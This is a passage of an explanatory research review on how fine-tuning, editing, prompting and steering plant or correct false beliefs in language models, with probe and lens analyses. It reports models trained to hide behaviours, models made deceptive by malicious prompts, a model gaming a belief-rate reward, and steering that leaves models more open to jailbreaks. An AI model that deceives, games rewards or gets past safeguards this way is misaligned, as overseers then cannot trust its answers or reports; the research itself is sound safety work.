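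The researchers counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one of 50 answers sampled before training was right. The answers were seven-digit codes, so this would rarely happen by luck. The model learned latent facts in 2.9 passes on average and the rest in 11.4. It learned faster when more of the samples had been right. Latent facts with at least 10 per cent correct samples took one pass on average, and the other latent facts took 3.4. Popular facts are more likely to be latent, but latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor of learning speed when the researchers allowed for how often each term and code appeared in the medical literature.

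The model also learned about 70 per cent of the facts for which it had shown no latent knowledge. Fifty samples could miss some stored facts, but they probably didn't miss most of several hundred obscure codes, so the experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model new facts.

The model mostly had to learn each fact separately. The researchers trained it on 400 terms from a second catalogue and withheld another 400. Of the withheld terms it initially got wrong, it got only 5.8 per cent right at any later point. These successes were more common where the model had latent knowledge, so training on some codes probably elicited others.

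In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues found the same difference in speed. They also found that as their model eventually learned the unfamiliar facts, it became more likely to give false answers about things it had known before. The later medical experiment fits this. Of the 43 codes that its model knew at the start, the model was more likely to forget those that were absent from the training data. The sample is small, but it suggests that repeating old facts during training helps to protect them.

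### Where the new fact goes

Unlike ROME, fine-tuning does not target a particular layer or token. Nief, Reber and colleagues (*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, 2025) looked for where fine-tuning's changes matter by running a model with its original weights at some token positions and its fine-tuned weights at others.

Researchers trained four small models on about 10,000 short texts and questions describing 1,000 invented facts about films, such as which actor starred alongside which. They gave each model a sentence that named one actor and stopped just before the other. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly the full effect of training. Using them everywhere except those two places reduced performance almost to that of the original model.

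Fine-tuned weights can therefore supply a new fact by two routes. They can add it to the residual stream at the name, where the original weights can use it later. They can also retrieve it at the last token, even if the representation of the name contains none of the new information. In some models and sentences either route was enough, and in others the model needed both. The results were similar for real films with shuffled casts, where the new facts contradicted what the models might have known.

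The researchers also tested the parts of the second route separately. The attention layers' weights could come from a model trained on similar sentences about other films, but the feed-forward networks in the last layers had to come from a model trained on the specific fact.

Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's top five, so the routes may be less reliable in ordinary use. Still, the second route may help explain why SDF makes a fact generalize further than an edit does. A single edit at the subject's name leaves the late layers unchanged, so they may keep retrieving the old answer.

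### When fine-tuning amounts to a steering vector

Some fine-tuning changes a model in a much simpler way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them made with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), to the models they came from. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. The average difference reflected the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

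In a small model trained on the false baking facts, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". When the researchers added it to the activations while the model was writing a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced a heading about the science of cake baking. They then gave the differences to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had trained on. Its answer for the cake model, technical cooking instructions, scored 3 out of 5. The constant part of the change seems to have carried the topic more clearly than the false claims. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of this trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended content less well.

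In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found tasks where adding a constant vector accounts for nearly all of fine-tuning's effect. In one, they trained Gemma 3 12B on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities. The training data never gave the city's real name, but the model could afterwards identify it as, say, Tokyo and answer questions about it. They fine-tuned with LoRA at a single layer, and the vectors it added on different texts nearly all lay along the same line. A steering vector trained from scratch and added at the codename worked at least as well as LoRA.

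This result is consistent with the argument that steering cannot install facts, because the vector got its information from training on data about this particular city. It needed very little information, since picking one city out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits and everything else about Tokyo was already in the weights. The researchers hypothesize that training finds a direction for a concept the model already represents.

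The changes fine-tuning makes to behaviour can be equally simple. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) averaged the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's activations before and after supervised fine-tuning, using prompts with no misleading cue. Adding this vector to the original model at one layer raised the rate at which it followed misleading cues from 0.18 to about 0.87, while a random vector had almost no effect. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors improved mathematics scores about as much as full training in nearly every comparison. LoRA mostly closed the remaining gaps.

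A vector that varies with the input can do more than a fixed one. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small functions that read the activation at each layer and compute what to add to it. They showed that, for small changes, this is closely equivalent to changing the weights, and their method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. Each method can still produce results that the other can't, because changing the feed-forward weights alters only what the feed-forward network adds to the residual stream, whereas a linear function applied after the addition has to act on the sum of the old stream and that contribution.

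Whether a method elicits or installs information therefore doesn't depend on whether it changes activations or weights. A developer can train a vector or a small function on text about a new fact, store it in a separate file and apply it at run time without changing the model's weights. This is still installation, because the file contains information from that text.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

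Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined fine-tuning with an inference-time method. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They then put a fact in the tag that the model had never trained on and asked it ordinary questions.

The original model acted on a fact given in the prompt, without attributing it to the prompt, in 9 per cent of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The fine-tuned model's answers presented the new fact as its own knowledge, included invented supporting details and described the true account as outdated. The model abandoned the fact more easily when challenged than a model with SDF training on the fact itself.

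The researchers also translated activations from the middle layers into words. When the original model processed a false fact from the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the fine-tuned model, they came up no more often than for true facts. The fine-tuned model may have stopped judging the fact to be false, or the thousands of documents in which nobody doubts the tagged fact may have suppressed the signs of doubt.

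In this case, fine-tuning changed how the model treats information in a particular place. It did not teach the model the new fact, which still has to be in the prompt on every run.

### Is the old belief erased?

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. The model computes with $W + BA$, and removing $BA$ restores the old model exactly. Even if a developer merges the two into one matrix, a rank-64 $BA$ responds to only 64 directions in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. For an input with no component along those directions, the merged matrix gives the same output as $W$.

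Models' behaviour also suggests that they can retain the truth after fine-tuning on false claims. Wang, Griffin and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve a physics problem, but it recognised the true account when it read the true and false ones side by side. Models chose the planted account much more often when the claims were less implausible. That doesn't show that they had lost the truth, because a false answer only has to be stronger than the true one to be chosen.

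Further training is a more demanding test of whether a model has lost knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger studied models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge. They retrained the models on some of the facts that unlearning had targeted, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88 per cent of its original level. Since the retraining didn't supply those facts, they must still have been in the weights.

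Wang, Griffin and colleagues proposed a similar test for SDF but did not run it. They did take models with planted beliefs and train them further on unrelated mathematics, which did not weaken the beliefs. Further training therefore does not always bring the truth back, though training on related facts might.

If a model should not know something, it may be safer never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filter dangerous material out of the original training data so that later tampering has no knowledge to recover.

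Learning speed is another possible test for planted beliefs. If a model that now outputs 450°F relearned 350°F in far fewer training passes than it needed for a comparable fact that was new to it, the old figure was probably still stored. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's results suggest the difference could be large enough to measure, but they did not test models with planted beliefs.

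## How do prompting, editing and fine-tuning compare when belief is tested?

Slocum and colleagues ran the same tests of generality, robustness and internal representation on prompting, knowledge editing and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). A persuasive prompt can make a model act on a false claim in many tasks, but the model usually drops the claim when challenged. Knowledge editing mostly fails even to make the model use the claim. After SDF, the model often keeps believing the claim despite counterarguments, instructions to doubt it and long reasoning, unless the claim is blatantly false.

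The robustness tests were designed for another purpose, but they are also attempts to correct an entrenched false belief at run time. Most of these attempts failed on the models trained with SDF.

### Twenty-four planted claims

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They sorted the claims into four grades by how hard each should be to plant. Two of the grades depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

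| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False events before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| False events after the cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

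The claim that cakes bake at 450°F is one of the blatant falsehoods. It comes with other bad advice, such as adding a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

Events after a model's training cutoff are a poor test of overriding a belief, because the model has no earlier belief about them. Llama tended to favour the false versions even without any intervention. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Syrian government, so a version in which the event never happened seemed more likely.

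The grades were a rule of thumb, so the researchers also looked for a measurement that would predict how well SDF works. The best predictor was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question with two options. It accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a weaker predictor.

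The prompting condition used the best of 20 system prompts. This worked better than putting 20 sample exchanges in the prompt, eight of which affirmed the claim, or pasting in the full description of the false world.

Editing was harder to set up because AlphaEdit replaces one object with another in a short sentence, so the researchers had to break each description into many small edits. A short edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" left out the context that would connect it to the others, but a longer sentence mixed unrelated words into the activation that AlphaEdit uses as its key. Adding rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. Editing may therefore have performed poorly partly because the claims were complex, although edited models also struggle with the consequences of single facts.

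### Using a claim that nobody has mentioned

Three tests checked whether a model uses the claim where it matters only indirectly:

- Downstream tasks are practical jobs, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe.
- Causal implications are questions about a consequence of the claim, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment.
- Fermi estimates are rough calculations whose result depends on the claim, such as a bakery's maintenance budget.

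One of the subtle falsehoods is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices matching ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, an effect supposedly discovered in 2018 by a fictional Dr Elena Marconi. When the researchers asked for help with a trading program, the prompted and SDF models proposed modelling this effect and cited Marconi. The edited model also used Fibonacci levels, but only as real traders use them on price charts. When asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the prompted and SDF models recommended the courses and cited the effect. The edited model weighed both options without mentioning it.

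Prompted and SDF models used the planted claims in most practical tasks, except when the claims were blatantly false. They also relied on them when answering questions several steps removed. For example, the false law of gravity affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF models gave the planted answer just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all their training documents were in English. AlphaEdit largely failed on all three tests.

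SDF also seems to change related beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports results from truth probes on two smaller Llama 3 models trained with SDF. The models' beliefs shifted on claims that would be more likely if the planted claim were true, but stayed largely stable on unrelated claims.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer in these tests fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers left unclear answers out of the percentages. In the Fermi estimates, an answer that mentioned no detail from either version counted as unclear. If a model made 100 estimates, of which 20 assumed the false oven temperature of 450°F, 5 assumed the true 350°F and 75 mentioned no temperature, it would score 20 out of 25, or 80 per cent, although only a fifth of its answers used the false figure. In the test of causal implications, an answer that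 left out the false details counted as true, so the same 100 answers would score 20 per cent. Comparing methods on one test is therefore safer than comparing scores between tests.

### Prompted claims under challenge

The prompted and SDF models looked much alike until the researchers challenged them.

| Challenge | Prompted model | SDF model |
|---|---|---|
| Telling it that its training included something false | Belief falls sharply | Belief falls slightly |
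| Asking it to find the error in a text that makes the claim | Often finds it | Usually misses it, except for the most blatant claims |
| Four turns of debate with Claude 4 Sonnet | Often gives up the claim | Usually keeps it, but less reliably for blatant claims |

In August 2022, for example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In the planted version, it passed by 52 to 48 per cent. After a warning that their training had included something false, the prompted and edited models answered that voters had defeated the amendment, but the SDF model answered that it had passed by 52 to 48.

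The researchers then showed each model its own answer, told it that a different model with false beliefs had written the text, and asked what was wrong. The prompted model replied that 59 per cent of voters had in fact rejected the amendment. The SDF model raised a minor objection about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked in the courts, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

The prompted model stated the truth once it was invited to doubt the false claim, so it evidently had the truth available throughout. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not really change what a model believes. The generality tests alone would have suggested that it does, because the prompted model used the false claim in code, advice and estimates much as a model that believed it would.

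Adding the persuasive system prompt to the SDF models also did not reliably strengthen the beliefs that SDF had planted. Belief rose marginally for subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, but fell significantly for blatant falsehoods. Perhaps a long argument for a strange claim gives the model more to doubt.

### Trying to correct a planted belief at run time

The challenges above are inference-time interventions meant to restore the truth in an SDF model that believes cakes bake at 450°F. The warning about its training included an instruction to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This works on a prompted model, which still has the truth stored and was only following its prompt. The SDF model can follow the instruction perfectly and still answer 450°F, because that is what it believes.

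In variations on this approach, the researchers told the model that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief, or that someone had fine-tuned it to believe something false. Belief fell only slightly. Putting an article about SDF in the system prompt did not lower belief at all, and neither did surrounding the question with up to ten distracting clauses.

Arguing with the SDF models worked little better. When the researchers pointed out facts that conflicted with a planted claim, the models often replied that the matter required a nuanced understanding and kept the claim. In debates, they pushed back and cited supporting details from the false story.

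The debates may not have been a very hard test, though. In the Kansas example, Claude mostly argued that a margin of 52 to 48 was too narrow to change the law so quickly, a bad argument because a narrow majority is enough to pass such an amendment. Claude did not tell the SDF model the real result.

Supplying the true account worked much better. In one experiment, the model appeared to search the web and receive a page with the full true story, and its belief in the planted claim fell substantially. The same account also had an effect when it came from a user, and the effect was larger when the user seemed more confident and authoritative. Putting the account in the system prompt had the weakest effect.

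This corrects the model at run time by supplying the truth for that run, not by eliciting it. A search result can mislead a model in the same way. When the researchers gave the original model a page supporting the false claim, it moved towards the falsehood about as far as the SDF model had moved towards the truth, for most grades of claim. The planted falsehoods were about as hard to dislodge with a web page as the truths they replaced. This is good evidence that the SDF model believed them, if a robust belief is one as stable as the model's ordinary knowledge.

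Blatant falsehoods were the main exception. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Asking for a critique substantially lowered belief in blatant falsehoods but had much less effect on the other grades. In some cases it worked better when the researchers said another model had written the text. This fits Tsui's finding that models correct errors in a user's message more readily than the same errors in their own replies.

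One explanation is that a model's other knowledge of physics still supports the true law of gravity, so the model can find the error just by looking for one. By contrast, almost nothing else the model knows depends on a vote in Kansas. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly argues that whether a belief changes with context probably depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it.

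### Thinking for longer

Calderon and colleagues found that letting a model think is one of the best ways to recover facts it has stored but cannot recall. Slocum and colleagues tested whether thinking would also overturn a planted belief. They used SDF on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, to plant two claims from each grade except events after the cutoff.

To lengthen the model's reasoning, the researchers asked for up to 30 steps, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, told it to think for anywhere from five seconds to a working day, or forced it to use an exact number of tokens. They also told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contradicted other known facts. None of the four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced belief in the planted claims.

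In one answer about cakes, Qwen described 350°F as common advice, compared it with 450°F and chose 450°F. The true figure, 350°F, was still in its weights and Qwen recalled it without help, so better recall could not have corrected this answer.

The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases for any claim. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on blatant falsehoods and away from it on more plausible ones. More reasoning would therefore not necessarily help with the plausible falsehoods, even if it made the model change its position more often.

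The researchers stopped the reasoning at 1,200 tokens, which is short by current standards, because the model then began to repeat itself. They suggest that current training in reasoning gives models no incentive to question their firmly held beliefs. The experiment can't rule out that a model trained with that incentive might do better.

### What truth probes detect

To test how the model represented the planted claims internally, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to the planted claims. They counted a claim as believed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

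Most claims met this standard with both SDF and prompting, except for the most blatant falsehoods. A good prompt can therefore change how a model represents a claim for as long as the prompt works. When the researchers added the warning about false training and ran the probe again, the prompted claims lost much more of their apparent truth than the SDF claims did. The activations changed in the same direction as the model's answers.

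The result is less clear for statements phrased as ordinary conversation. The probe often favoured the false version of these statements even in the original model, which suggests that it did not transfer well to that format. The model also may not use what the probe detects, as Roy and colleagues' failure to correct answers by steering suggests.

The researchers then made the test stricter with adversarial probes, which train on planted claims as well as ordinary ones. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 ordinary subjects. Each probe trained on 59 of these 60 and classified statements about the remaining one. The true planted claims stop the probe from treating everything in the generated documents as false.

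Suppose an activation has three numbers that represent how true a claim seems, whether the claim came from generated documents, and how surprising it is. The ordinary probe uses only the first number, while the adversarial probe learns to subtract twice the third.

| Statement | Activation | Ordinary probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
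| Planted truth | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Planted falsehood | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

Both probes can be accurate on ordinary statements, but only the adversarial probe detects the planted falsehood. This doesn't show that the model secretly disbelieves the claim, because the first number is the same for the planted falsehood as for a true statement.

The adversarial probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the SDF claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The researchers analysed one of these probes and found features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also for whether something is normal or unusual. The generated documents contained far more words for surprise than ordinary web pages. The probe may have learned to recognise this wording, so its success is weak evidence that the model disbelieved the claims.

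### Belief or persistent role-play?

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing a believer. The post suggests testing harmful beliefs, because a model might refuse to play a role it considers harmful, but adds that this does not fully solve the problem.

Slocum and colleagues found some evidence against the role-play explanation. They prompted the original model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. It stuck to the claim much less often than the SDF model did, at least for subtle falsehoods and false events dated before the training cutoff. The prompted model also gave up its claims more easily when told to scrutinise them.

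Experiments with the training data support the same conclusion. Models trained on documents that opened with a notice saying they were false still came to believe most of the claims, and the notice weakened belief only in the blatantly false ones. But when the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that the claim was true, it did not believe the claim once those instructions were removed. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it believes.

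The model could still be playing a role so stable that no test has yet interrupted it. On a functional definition of belief, the difference between playing a role and believing matters only if some situation would make the model drop the role. A capable model might recognise such a situation when the testers don't, so this objection is stronger for more capable models than for Llama 3.3 70B.

### A model that accepts claims from its prompt

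Prompting fails partly because the model treats the claim as something it has been told. Sutradhar and Roger largely removed this habit in Qwen3-8B by training it on thousands of tagged facts. They define the belief rate as the share of answers that act on a new fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 to 0.86.

Before training, the model often went along with a fact in the tag but almost always mentioned the source. After training, it came close to SDF on causal implications and Fermi estimates. It did less well on practical tasks, where it cited the prompt much more often. It was also weak on events after the cutoff, which it attributed to the prompt because it had no other knowledge of them. Claims about such events were among the easiest to plant with ordinary SDF.

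The difference was bigger when the models were challenged. Sutradhar and Roger asked each model about a false fact, said that reliable sources contradicted its answer, then said they had checked and told it to correct itself. The original model maintained the false fact through both rebuttals in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 per cent. That is a large improvement on prompting alone, though still short of SDF.

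The method may also work less well on larger models. After training on 1,000 or more facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 per cent of the facts, but it acted without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases. It was mostly following the tag. By contrast, in Slocum and colleagues' tests of SDF on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief stayed level or grew with model size.

### Reading doubt with a Jacobian lens

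A model might act on a claim while representing it internally as false. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger translated activations from the middle of the network into words using a Jacobian lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The simplest way to do this is to apply the unembedding matrix $U$ directly to a middle layer's activation. But later layers transform the activation before the model turns it into words, so the direct reading can be misleading. The Jacobian lens first applies a matrix $J_l$ that approximates how changes at layer $l$ affect the final layer:

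$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Suppose the activation is (0, 3), and the score for the word "wrong" is the first number in the final layer. A direct reading gives "wrong" a score of 0. If later layers swap the two numbers, $J_l$ also swaps them, producing (3, 0), so the lens gives "wrong" a score of 3.

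Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on 24 short texts. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer came from a list of about 50 English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These are the average counts at the end of the tag:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
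| SDF | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF | A false fact from another SDF model | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model therefore registered the falsehood as soon as it read the tag, before anyone asked a question. The SDF models still registered other falsehoods, but not the ones they had learned. Fitting a separate lens on each trained model did not change the results, so they were not due to the original lens failing on those models.

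A low count does not prove belief, however. The trained models also produced fewer falsity words for false statements outside the tag, with the count falling from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so training seems to have weakened this signal of doubt in general. Although the count was close to zero for tagged facts, the model still abandoned them in about half of the conversations with rebuttals. The count also did not predict which facts the model would abandon (the correlation was 0.03).

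### Rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag

After this training, the model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer. Sutradhar and Roger tried to stop this with reinforcement learning. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it treated the fact as true and never mentioned the tag or prompt, even in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose and matched SDF's on some tests.

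This training makes the belief rate harder to trust, because the reward is almost the same as the measure. Suppose a model acts on the fact in all 100 answers but cites the tag in 60 of them, so its belief rate is 40 per cent. If training only teaches it to leave out the citations, the rate rises to 100 per cent even though what the model takes to be true hasn't changed.

Earlier attempts show that a model can easily earn this kind of reward without believing anything. In one run with a high learning rate, the model almost stopped reasoning and reached a belief rate of 100 per cent. In another, the researchers required a minimum length of reasoning, but 17 per cent of the rewarded answers showed no real belief.

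Measures that the reward did not target are somewhat reassuring. The model kept the fact through both rebuttals in 55 per cent of conversations, up from 47 per cent, and the lens still detected little doubt. But the model did slightly worse than before on questions that took the true fact for granted. I therefore treat the higher belief rate mainly as evidence that the model learned to stop mentioning its source, though it may also have become slightly more robust.

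### What SDF does to a model's sense of what is real

Training on confident documents about things that don't exist could make a model too ready to accept other inventions. Sutradhar and Roger asked whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}.$$

They used 24 real things, such as the mineral olivine, and 24 invented counterparts, such as "orrenite". The last column is the difference between the two averages.

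| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to accept the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The SDF models had each learned only one false fact, but on average they gave unrelated made-up things a 34 per cent chance of being real. They did not become less sure of real things, and they still recognised most famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, as fictional. The model trained on facts in a tag was damaged less, even though its training documents covered far more falsehoods.

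The comparison may exaggerate the harm from SDF, because these SDF models appear to have been trained only on generated documents, while the other model's training data also included ordinary questions with the original model's answers. The web pages and tag that Slocum and colleagues added to their training data might also protect a model's ability to tell what is real, but neither study tested this.

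### Would it be easier to restore a truth?

Both studies replaced truths with falsehoods. A developer correcting a model would usually want to do the opposite, which may well be easier. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF works better on claims to which the original model assigns a higher probability, and a true claim usually fits better with a model's other knowledge. Blatant falsehoods failed first, apparently for the same reason.

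But a falsehood from a model's original training may also fit with the model's related beliefs. Many texts can repeat a popular misconception along with the reasons people give for it, much as SDF documents do. Earlier research that Hase and colleagues cite also found that planting a falsehood was easier than correcting a mistaken belief.

A planted belief should also be easier to correct in one respect, because the model learned the truth first and often still has it stored, as Qwen's remark about 350°F shows. Even so, doubt, argument and longer thinking mostly failed to correct planted beliefs. If a model had a misconception and had never learned the truth, the same methods would have no stored truth to bring out.

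These tests also covered only isolated facts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted them to a belief about reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). Training a model to hack rewards can make it misbehave more widely, and the belief SDF planted did not prevent this. A belief about what is acceptable may need to be more deeply held than a belief about ovens before it changes what a model learns from later training.

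### Steering and contrastive decoding

Neither study tested steering or contrastive decoding, and there seems to be no published experiment that steers an SDF model back to the truth. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering made Llama 3.3 70B honest again after a malicious system prompt told it to deceive. Slocum and colleagues used the same model, but their tests showed that a prompted model still has the truth available.

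*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) comes closer, because it studies models fine-tuned on wrong answers. But its steering experiment pushed the honest model towards falsehood and did not test whether steering could correct the mistrained model. An initial pilot had negligible or inconsistent effects.

Slocum and colleagues steered an SDF model along the average difference between its activations and the original model's, but only in the direction that training had already moved them. No one seems to have reported steering in the opposite direction. Doing so might stop a model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations, but it would correct the temperature only if the false belief depended on the constant part of the change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests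 that this part carries the topic more clearly than it does the false claims.

Contrastive decoding could certainly restore the truth if the developer still had the original model. Højmark and Scheurer added a multiple of the difference between the two models' logits to strengthen a planted fact, and subtracting it would weaken one:

$$z' = z_{\text{SDF}} - \alpha\,(z_{\text{SDF}} - z_{\text{base}}).$$

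With $\alpha = 1$, this gives exactly the original model's prediction, so it would answer 350°F whenever the original model did. That correct answer would come from the original model's weights, not from those of the model that believes 450°F. If a model learned a falsehood during its original training, there is no earlier version with the correct belief.

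## What follows for safety measures that act only at run time?

Run-time measures have some advantages over retraining. A developer who finds a fault in a deployed model can quickly add a system prompt or a steering vector, and can remove it just as quickly because the weights haven't changed. Building a steering vector takes little data. The developer can also apply the measure to only some requests, for example when a probe detects signs of dishonesty.

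The experiments that made Llama 3.3 70B honest again under a malicious system prompt give an idea of what such a measure can achieve. The researchers took 50 scenarios, had the model respond to each under an honest and a malicious system prompt, and trained a classifier to separate the two sets of activations. This gave them a direction for honesty and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. They then steered along the same direction in four other settings (all figures are percentages):

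| Setting | What they measured | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, where models are under pressure to lie | Honesty score | 53.6 | 81.2 |
| Among Us, a game in which impostors must deceive the crew | Games the crew won when only the impostors were steered | 49 | 95 |
| Models trained to hide a behaviour | How often an AI investigator discovered it | 42–44 | 83–91 |
| A model fine-tuned on risky financial data | MASK honesty score | 46.2 | 79.4 |

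In the last two settings, fine-tuning had put the fault into the weights, but a vector taken from the model before that fine-tuning still helped. A developer might therefore be able to reuse one vector on later versions of a model. But the correction was partial. The model trained on financial data gave misaligned answers 41 per cent of the time without steering and 24 per cent with it, compared with none before the fine-tuning.

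Most of these figures come from a method that leaves honest tokens alone and moves dishonest ones to a fixed target. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 4, and two tokens lie at −3 and −0.1. Both move to 4, though the second was barely on the dishonest side. A gentler method mirrors each token across the boundary, so −3 becomes 3 and −0.1 becomes 0.1. This matters because many tokens in ordinary, harmless answers lie close to the boundary.

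On everyday requests, the model steered to the fixed target beat the unsteered model in about 9 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality. Ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every token, did equally badly. The mirror method reached 42 per cent and still raised the MASK score to 75.5. The loss of quality makes the Among Us result harder to interpret, because an impostor can also lose by playing badly. The crew won 80 per cent of games with the mirror method, which is better evidence that honesty made the difference because this method reduces quality less.

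The researchers estimated about a 40 per cent chance that their method could run permanently without adjustment for each deployment. The best layer alone differed a good deal between models, falling near layer 26 of 80 in Llama and layer 32 of 64 in a Qwen model.

### How often steering succeeds

Steering vectors proved unreliable in wide testing in 2024. The same vector could work on one input and fail on another, and some behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength. Some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. In some cases, steering reduced the quality of answers to complex questions as much as halving the model's training computation would.

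Researchers now choose the layer and the contrasting examples more carefully, and selective steering avoids some of the damage. Researchers can also partly predict which steering attempts will fail. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million answers from three small models, steering them towards 150 concepts such as using emojis, asking a clarifying question or answering as a caring peer. An attempt succeeded if the answer was coherent and showed the concept. It could fail because the concept was missing, or because the steering was so strong that the model no longer answered the question.

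Only 11 to 23 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. Many attempts used strengths that were too weak or too strong, so a developer who tuned the strength would do better. But the range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and, to a lesser extent, between prompts, so a setting that works in testing may fail on untested requests.

Fan and colleagues let the steered model write a few tokens, ran the same tokens through the model without steering, and compared the activations. They trained a classifier on the differences to predict which of the three outcomes would follow. On concepts it had not seen, the classifier had a macro-F1 score of about 0.7. Macro-F1 averages performance over the three outcomes, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Guessing would score about 0.33 if the outcomes were equally common.

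A developer could use such a predictor to find a good steering strength with little compute, or to stop a steered answer that is about to go wrong. It would be less help in correcting false beliefs. A judge can see whether an answer contains emojis, but can't tell whether "350°F" is correct without knowing the right temperature. Even a judge who knew it couldn't tell from the answer whether the model would use the same figure in its next calculation.

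### Side effects near the target

Tests of a steered model's general ability can miss damage to behaviours closely related to the one being steered. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods for such damage on models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then checked general ability, refusal of harmful requests, and refusal of harmful requests accompanied by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards.

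All the methods reduced unnecessary refusals. General ability hardly changed, and the models still refused plainly harmful requests. But the models became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even with methods designed to preserve proper refusals, including one that removes from the steering vector whatever it shares with the direction for refusing harmful requests.

The ordinary tests could miss this. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses any request with a danger score above 0, and steering lowers every score by 2.

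| Request | Score before steering | Score after steering | Steered model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop knife | 1 | −1 | Answers |
| Harmful request | 5 | 3 | Refuses |
| Harmful request with a jailbreak | 1 | −1 | Answers |

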